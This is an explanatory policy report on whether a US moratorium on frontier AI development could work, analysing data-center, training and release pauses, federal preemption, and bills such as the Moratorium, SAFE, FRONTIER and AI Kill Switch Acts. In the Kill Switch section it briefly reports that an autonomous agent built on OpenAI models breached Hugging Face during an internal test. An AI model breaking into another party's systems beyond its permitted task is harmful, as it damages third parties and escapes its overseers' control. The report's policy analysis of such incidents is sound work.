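# Whether a national pause on frontier AI development can work: enforcement, jurisdiction and whether federal rules must come first

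## What a national pause would stop, and who has power over it

A pause on frontier AI development is a temporary halt to some part of the work that produces frontier models. These are among the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and developers usually train them with the most computing power. A company can pause its own work, or a government can impose a pause by law. Such a legal pause is called a moratorium, whether or not it has a fixed end date. A national moratorium would bind every firm in the country, including those that don't want to pause.

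In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to stop new data centers until national safeguards exist, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that voters also gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto on its own, and President Donald Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. A month after the vote, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign,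 modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to stop the construction of data centers, while Irreplaceable calls for stopping the models themselves. The difference matters because several parties handle a frontier model, in several places, before it reaches the public.

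### How a frontier model is made

A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for specialized memory and lithography machines, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drawn up plans for an international halt. Data center owners install the chips in large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, the Los Angeles Times reports. The resulting processing power is called compute, which engineers measure in chips or in operations (FLOP).

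The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, each time it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which some developers own and others rent. In post-training, which needs less compute and more human labour, developers refine the model with specialised examples and rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

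The developer then connects the finished model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, and puts it to use. The first users are often the developer's own staff. To release the model to outsiders, the developer can either keep the weights and let customers send requests over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

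Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett says training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few can run it. A government that waits until a model exists therefore has many more places to watch.

### Three points at which a pause can act

A pause can apply to construction, training or release. A construction pause legally halts the building or upgrading of AI data centers. It limits the growth of compute but leaves existing data centers running, so their owners could start training a new frontier model in them the day after the ban took effect. Research would also continue, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and the width of that range shows how poorly the rate can be measured. A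 construction pause could also affect banking, telehealth and online shopping, which the industry's Data Center Coalition points out run on data centers too. How much it would affect them depends on how the law defines an AI data center.

Like the construction pause, a halt to the production of AI chips would limit the growth of compute but would not affect the chips that firms already own. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a worldwide halt and argues that rival countries could easily check each other's compliance, since chip factories are few, expensive and hard to hide.

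A training pause is a legal halt to training models above a stated size or capability, whatever building the chips are in. This comes closer to what most advocates of a pause are worried about. People could still use existing models, and developers could still train smaller ones. Construction could also continue, so a developer might end the pause with many more chips than it had at the start. It is harder to decide where to set the limit. A legislature could cap pre-training compute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A cap on pre-training alone would cover neither. Barnett and colleagues treat the power to restrict training, post-training and use as three separate capacities, and a government may have one without the others.

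A release pause is an order that forbids a developer to offer a finished model to some or all users. It is probably the simplest pause to administer, because it concerns one product from one firm and people would quickly notice a breach. It also stops the least. Unless the order covers internal use as well, the developer can still use the model to help design the next one. Someone could also steal the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The order must also come before the developer publishes the weights, because it can do nothing about them afterwards. For reasons like these, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for acting earlier, with controls on the supply and use of compute that would take effect before anyone trains a dangerous system.

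### The firms a pause would bind

Four kinds of firm matter to a national pause. Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, design and train the models. Cloud and data center companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, own the buildings and rent out the compute. Chip makers supply the hardware, and Lau and colleagues describe Nvidia as the leading chip maker. Electric utilities connect the data centers to the grid. These categories overlap. Google, for example, trains models, owns data centers and designs its own chips.

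Each kind of pause restricts a different group. A construction pause directly restricts data center owners and affects developers only later, as compute runs short. A training pause restricts developers, though cloud companies would be useful sources of evidence because they know who has rented very large numbers of chips and for how long. A release pause restricts the developer and anyone who distributes its model.

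Utilities don't develop AI, but data centers need electricity, so a state that wants to slow construction can do it by restricting their electricity connections. This approach may be becoming less effective. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have promised Trump that they will build or buy new power generation for their data centers, and a site with its own generators depends less on the local utility.

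### Who can give the order

The Constitution gives Congress specific powers and leaves the rest to the states. For AI, the most important power it gives Congress is to regulate commerce between the states, under Article I, Section 8. The Supreme Court has limited that power (Congressional Research Service, 2018), but regulating a business that rents chips in one state to train a model for customers in all fifty falls well within those limits on any ordinary reading. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025), which defends state regulation, concedes that Congress clearly has the power to regulate AI.

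States have a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. It covers land use, which states mostly delegate to counties and towns, and gives states much of the control over water. State commissions also oversee local electricity service and its price to customers. These powers work well for a construction pause, because a data center needs a site, water and a power line, and cannot get them without local consent. They work less well for a training pause, because a developer can move a training run to chips in another state without moving any employees.

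When federal and state law conflict, federal law overrides state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two forms. Congress may state in the text of a law that it overrides state rules, or courts may infer that it does from the law's structure and purpose. Preemption can also be partial. A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states set stricter ones. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which a state may require cleaner water than the federal standard does. A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter standards.

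The choice between a floor and a ceiling could determine which state and local bans survive a federal pause. If Congress halted data center construction for two years, a state could keep its own ban in place afterward under a federal floor, but would have to end it under a ceiling. A federal ceiling that set only modest conditions for new data centers could override every stricter local moratorium in the country. Congress had not settled the question by early December 2026, according to the Associated Press. The debate is currently moving toward a floor. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills on frontier models, would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers as introduced, but one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping the more protective state laws.

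Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress also cannot order states to enact or enforce a federal program, though it can command private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* traces the rule through two 1990s cases. In *New York v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that states either take ownership of radioactive waste or adopt certain laws about it. In *Printz v. United States*, it struck down a requirement that state officers run background checks on handgun buyers. Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States* adds that Congress may still offer states money to cooperate.

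Congress could forbid Amazon from building a data center in Ohio, but it could not order an Ohio zoning board to refuse the permit or state inspectors to check the site. A national pause would therefore need federal staff to enforce it, or states willing to help.

The same rule limits Congress when it wants to prevent state pauses. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI (also called a moratorium, though it would have halted laws rather than AI development). Just Security argued that the ban was probably unconstitutional because it gave orders to states without regulating private conduct. The argument relies on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The argument would be much weaker against a statute that placed real federal duties on AI developers and preempted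 state rules on the same subject.

### Two possible orders

Under a pause-first approach, a halt starts at once and lasts until Congress passes rules, as in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Under a rules-first approach, Congress sets up a regulator, definitions and inspection powers before anyone orders a halt. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes bills of this second kind, which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Under either approach, a moratorium needs an exit condition, which sets out what must happen before it ends.

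### The open letter of 2023

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

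The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause only on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. The institute suggested the total computation in a training run as a workable measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". It was vaguer about enforcement, and Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work.

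The laboratories did not pause, and no government forced them to. When the six months ran out, Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". After a year, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. The episode does not prove that pauses fail, since nobody tried one. A six-month pause would also have ended before the new safeguards were ready, because the institute itself expected them to take longer than that.

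### Four tests for a pause

Whether a pause works depends on four questions, and a pause can do well on some of them and badly on others.

1. Can a government order it lawfully? The answer varies with who gives the order and with the point at which the pause acts. A county can refuse a building permit but has no obvious way to stop a training run in another state.
2. Can the authorities see a breach and punish it? A half-built data center is visible from the road. A training run inside an existing one looks, from outside, much like any other heavy use of the same chips.
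3. Does the activity move elsewhere? Displacement is the movement of paused activity to a place where it is still allowed, whether that is the next county or another country. The Future of Life Institute's answer in 2023 was that six months would be too short for other countries to catch up, which is not an answer available to anyone who proposes a pause of several years.
4. Does the pause end for the intended reason? A moratorium that is meant to last until safeguards exist may instead run out on a fixed date, or a later legislature may repeal it with the safeguards still unwritten. It may also outlast its purpose, if its exit condition is one that Congress never gets round to meeting.

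## What the bills before Congress would do

The main federal proposal for a construction pause is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. Several rival bills would let construction continue and set up a regulator that could halt a particular model or company.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

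The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with several pages of warnings from AI executives and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a long quotation from the 2023 open letter. The clauses that follow are about buildings and hardware, and none of them restricts AI training inside the United States.

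A site can count as an AI data center because of its use or its hardware. The use test covers sites that "are used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The text does not define "at scale", so a court would have to decide whether the ban covers a hospital group that runs diagnostic models on its own servers. Read literally, "are used" also excludes a half-built data center, although a judge would probably read the clause to include intended use.

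The hardware test is more exact. It covers a site with more than 20 megawatts of power capacity or peak load if it can also deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid. AI chips draw more power and give off more heat than ordinary servers, so dense racks and liquid cooling are reasonable signs of AI work. But a large liquid-cooled computer used for weather forecasting could meet the test without running any AI model, so the Data Center Coalition's worry about other online services has some basis. Connected sites under common control count as one, so an owner couldn't escape the ban by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

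From the day of enactment, construction "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" covers projects already under way, so crews would have to stop work on them. The text has no exemption for projects with permits, signed contracts or financing. It also doesn't specify whether the owner, the contractor or the tenant whose chips are being installed must stop.

The ban on upgrades may matter more than the ban on new buildings, because an owner can add a great deal of compute to an existing data center by replacing old chips with new ones. The bill's definition of a data center includes server racks, so installing racks of newer chips could count as an illegal upgrade. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading", and an owner could argue that replacing worn-out chips with current ones is ordinary maintenance. If courts let owners replace chips freely, compute would keep growing in existing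 data centers. A plain-language summary of the bill, *Section by Section*, adds to the uncertainty. It describes a ban on building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects", while the bill itself covers both new and existing ones.

The bill does not address state law. Stricter local bans would probably survive, because a company can obey both a federal and a local ban by not building.

### How the moratorium would end

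The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress enacted one or more laws to ensure a list of outcomes:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI, through policies to prevent job displacement and a public share in the wealth of AI companies.
- New or upgraded data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies.
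- Those data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards.
- Affected communities can approve or reject them.

Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet literally. It is hard to see how a law could guarantee that no new data center ever raises anyone's electricity bill. One of the new laws must also expressly end the moratorium, so an owner couldn't resume building by arguing in court that Congress had met the conditions in substance.

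The clause doesn't guarantee the safeguards, though, because no Congress can bind a later one. A future Congress could, with the president's agreement, repeal the ban and leave the rest of the list undone. In practice, the list shows what the sponsors want in exchange for lifting the ban.

### Inspectors without fines

The Energy Department would check compliance. Its secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The department would also publish a quarterly report on every AI data center, covering 11 subjects that include water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The list does not include the number of chips at each site or the models that run on them. Officials might notice from the reports that a site's electricity use had jumped, but they would learn little about AI development.

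The bill sets no fine or criminal penalty, either in its official text or in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on Sanders's website. The nearest thing to a sanction is the power over future permits. Its value is doubtful because data centers get most of their permits from state and local governments, and the anti-commandeering rule prevents Congress from ordering those governments to refuse them.

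The Justice Department could probably still ask a federal court to order a company to stop building a data center, and anyone who defied the order would risk being held in contempt. But an administration that disliked the law would have to bring those lawsuits, perhaps one for each site. A company that expected to earn billions from a data center might keep building until a judge intervened. The bill would rely heavily on firms' willingness to obey unless Congress added a schedule of fines, which it could easily do.

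### The export ban

The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those on the exit list. The ban would cover hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI models at scale elsewhere, and would also apply to re-exports and to transfers within those countries. *Section by Section* says the aim is global coordination on AI safety. That fits the bill's findings, in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they would support slowing down if other countries did too.

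The United States hasn't passed the laws on the list, and probably no country would qualify on the first day. The export ban has no set end date. After American construction resumed, it would still apply to every country that had not passed similar laws. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a much narrower proposal, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and lawmakers are trying to attach language from it to the annual defense bill, Lau and colleagues report.

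### Bills that would create a regulator

Three other bills would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is revising the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced in July.

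MONITOR would create a licensing system under which a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. If officials did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. It would also partly meet the moratorium bill's first condition for ending the moratorium, though that condition applies to AI products in general. It would not meet the conditions on jobs, electricity bills or local consent.

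The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards. They would test models both before internal use and before release, so the act would cover internal use, which a pause on releases alone would miss. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

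SAFE is also the first bill to directly address the pace of development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the inputs companies use to develop them. Those inputs presumably include compute, in which case CAISI could impose something close to a training pause by capping a company at the compute it already uses. Such a cap would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability, because inspectors can count chips but researchers have no agreed unit for capability.

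CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that could require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

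Most of SAFE's duties would begin 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. Until those duties begin, the Commerce Secretary could stop models without most of the testing system that is supposed to identify the dangerous ones. The sponsors describe the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

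### What would justify a halt

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a high bar for an emergency order. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer therefore couldn't always avoid the law by doing less pre-training and more work afterward. Companies that spend more on AI development fall into higher tiers.

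The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for a company that refused, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with developing or releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

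To use this power, an official would need evidence of a specific danger at a specific company, and the company would hold much of it. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would not be enough. The power suits an emergency at one company but would be a poor basis for a national pause.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's revision would add audits and disclosure on recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues still consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to independent verification organizations. Under FRONTIER's July text, a new under secretary of commerce would license these organizations.

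The bills have changed most in how they treat state law. The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) objected that FRONTIER's July text would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. Trahan's November outline made the bill a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. These bills regulate developers, so they probably never posed much risk to local bans on data center construction.

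### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to order a halt. Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it on 23 July 2026. Companies would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. DHS could order emergency action in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

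This bill has the clearest penalties. Broadband Breakfast reports that a company could owe up to $2 million a day for a violation, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at U.S. cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year, so unless the law treated it as part of an older product, DHS might have no power over it in its first months, when its risks are least understood.

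The bill has a larger gap for accidents during testing. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and only systems that a company offers to third parties. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach that prompted the bill began during an internal test with an unreleased model, so DHS would probably have had no power to act on it.

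The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers have to provoke dangerous behavior to find it, and they might test less if they had to report every bad laboratory result as an incident. But Congress could limit the exemption to incidents that stay inside the test, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers does much the same harm to the victim whether or not the attack started as an exercise.

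### Proposals to halt development itself

The closest proposal in Congress to a general training pause comes from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who announced a plan on 3 September to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. WLRN reports that their summary defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. According to an opinion column by Kyler (2026), *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*, the plan would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safeguards, with severe penalties for violations.

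Casar's proposed ban, which he was still promoting on 30 November, would be a pause-first bill aimed at models. Its definition of the models covered would need work, because existing models already outperform most people at some cognitive tasks and fail at others. Developers would also have to know before training whether the ban would cover a model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington would reach a similar result through licensing. Under her National AI Charter Act, Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and these charters would come up for renewal every 10 years. A new federal authority would charter smaller companies, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Jayapal has published a framework but has not introduced a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal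 Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

### The five main bills compared

A dash marks a point on which the sponsors' summaries and press reports cited above give no detail.

| | Moratorium Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is stopped** | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous; growth beyond set limits | Release of an advanced model without approval | Development that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Operation of a covered system after an incident |
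| **Who orders it** | Congress, in the law itself | Commerce Secretary; CAISI for growth limits | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | DHS |
| **Inspection** | Energy Department subpoenas, written questions and site visits | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent organizations with a federal license | Company reports to DHS within 15 days of an incident |
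| **Penalty** | None | Civil penalties | — | Civil or criminal (July version) | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| **State law** | No clause | Floor | Stronger state laws survive | Floor (November outline) | — |
| **Start** | Day of enactment | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | — | — | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
| **End** | When Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends it | — | When the government approves the model | — | — |

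### The votes

Few members of Congress have formally backed a moratorium on data center construction. Sanders introduced S. 4214 without a cosponsor. At the end of August, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed 15 sponsors of the House version, all Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez. A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House when every member votes.

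Support has become more visible since the election. On 17 November several current and incoming House Democrats called for the moratorium at an event outside the Capitol hosted by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch. They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how most major bills reach the House floor. Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair an appropriations subcommittee, spoke about energy prices, strain on the grid and pollution, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

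Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined the call. Lawrence has also called for a pause on AI development itself, according to Crowell & Moring. Supporters don't all share the same grievance. A member who mainly wants lower electricity bills might settle for a law that makes data centers pay their own costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance one such bill, which would change federal permitting and direct energy regulators to protect ratepayers from data center costs.

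Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Republicans still control both chambers, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

The new majorities would still leave the moratorium's supporters short of the votes they need. The bill has 15 sponsors in the House, far fewer than the Democrats' 259 seats. Even if every Democrat backed it, the party's 56 senators would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the members voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

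A veto is likely. When Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump replied that strong regulation would drive their companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He has since encouraged industry "self-policing", according to the Associated Press, and signed a voluntary accord with industry leaders.

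The regulator bills have better prospects, though they face the same veto. Maloy, a Utah Republican, is a sponsor of SAFE, and Moran, a Texas Republican, is a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act. But Obernolte, the Republican who helped write FRONTIER, has not signed on to Trahan's changes. Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a broader safety framework with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

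If a moratorium became law, a bill to lift it would also ordinarily need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep construction frozen even after a majority of Congress had turned against the moratorium.

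## Whether federal rules must come before a pause

The Moratorium Act would stop construction before Congress had written any of the safeguards its sponsors want. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that Congress should regulate the technology itself instead. Purser shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but doubts that a ban on buildings would address them. Some people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity also oppose the bill. They expect it to delay frontier models by only months and worry that it would tie AI safety to left-wing politics and make stronger laws harder to pass.

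A pause plausibly needs five things: a usable definition, an agency with staff and inspection powers, a penalty, a use for the time gained, and an achievable exit condition. The dispute over whether federal rules must come first is about which of these Congress could put in the same law as the pause and which would take years to build.

### A definition that someone can apply

Purser objects that the Moratorium Act's definition covers too much. Ordinary corporate and cloud data centers can also have dense server racks and large power supplies, and AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. But an inspector could still apply the definition, because power capacity and power per rack are easy to measure. New York's executive order uses an even simpler test, pausing state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to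 Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). An overly broad definition would stop some harmless projects, but Congress could write a better one without creating a regulator first.

A training pause could use a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets one at 10²⁶ operations, and Biometric Update describes another bill that would use the same number to decide which models the Energy Department tests. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Barnett cites a range in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁵ after 18 months, so developers could train it legally.

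Someone with technical staff and the legal power to change the threshold would therefore have to keep lowering it. The Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security update its definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware. Annual updates might be too slow if the faster estimates are right.

### Inspectors and penalties

Congress could have an existing department inspect construction sites, as the Moratorium Act does. The department would need more staff, but inspectors already know how to tell whether construction is under way.

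A training pause would need much more preparation. Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and use monitoring devices to distinguish training from ordinary use. Barnett says these devices must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before governments can rely on them. The plan is designed for rival countries that don't trust each other, so a domestic pause that tolerated some cheating could work with less preparation.

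*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) supports the view that governments haven't prepared. It surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none fully set out when a stopped system could restart.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. The missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of informational, economic or societal harm, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system in cases of physical harm or harm by AI agents that act on their own. Two language models classified the incidents. All the incidents involved systems already in use, so they are only indirect evidence about training. Still, Congress can grant legal authority in a day, but it can't create technical ability that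 quickly.

Both kinds of pause need a penalty, but Congress could include one in the law that orders the pause. The size of the penalty matters more than whether it is enacted first. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that one of the regulator bills sets a fine of $1 million per violation. That is 0.1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion data center campus, whereas the Kill Switch Act's top fine of $20 million a day would reach $1 billion in 50 days.

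### A use for the time, and a way out

Purser asks what Congress plans to do with the time a moratorium would buy. Some local pauses have a reasonable answer. New York's order directs the state's environmental agency to identify possible new rules for data centers while the pause lasts. Brookings argues that moratoria work only if officials use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent, and bring legislators, companies and residents together. The Moratorium Act requires quarterly reports on data centers but leaves the new laws to Congress's usual process.

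Purser proposes that Congress fund a federal body, a stronger version of today's CAISI, that could require evaluations of frontier models. Purser also suggests protection for whistleblowers, chip export controls without the bill's labor and environmental conditions, and better unemployment insurance. Some of the critics most worried about extinction instead want a treaty that would ban superintelligence and have international monitors check how countries use their data centers.

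These remedies would take very different amounts of time. Congress could create an evaluation body by itself, and the SAFE AI Act already comes close to what Purser wants. A treaty would need both China's agreement and monitoring technology that each side trusted. If a treaty has to come before any halt, the United States could wait many years.

A halt can end on a fixed date, when an official makes a finding, or when Congress passes another law. A fixed date is certain to arrive, so it is a workable way to end a construction pause. It is a poor way to end a training pause meant to prevent dangerous models, because developers could resume even if no one had learned to make the models safe. An official's finding would be more useful, but the official would need tests and people to run them.

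### The risk of a partisan backlash

Purser fears that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing issue when it needs support from both parties. The fear was reasonable in the spring, when Sanders introduced his bill without a cosponsor. It has less basis now that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has called for a data center moratorium, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, has said he would support local ones.

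Politicians also have an electoral reason to listen. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites an analysis of the midterms in which the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose. But Matt Hasan, an economist who spoke to Newsweek, warns against assuming that a coalition demanding accountability is ready to halt construction nationally. The new Republican interest is also mostly about electricity bills and local harm, so it doesn't show that AI safety would remain a bipartisan cause if Congress fought over a moratorium.

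### The case for halting first

The sponsors of the Moratorium Act say it would slow AI to "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Sanders says Congress is far behind in understanding AI. Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal law for harms that have already happened, including sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, and wants data center construction to stop until Congress has a framework.

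The argument against waiting for federal rules is that delay could make a pause harder to impose. While Congress debates, companies finish more data centers, and closing a data center is much harder than refusing permission to build one. Barnett adds that restraint could become politically harder as businesses and the public come to depend on AI, investors bet on further progress, and AI companies gain influence. By the time Congress agrees on good rules, it may no longer have the votes for a pause.

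This argument is persuasive for land, water and electricity, where the harm comes from the data center itself. It is less persuasive for frontier models, because developers could keep improving them in existing data centers while Congress wrote rules.

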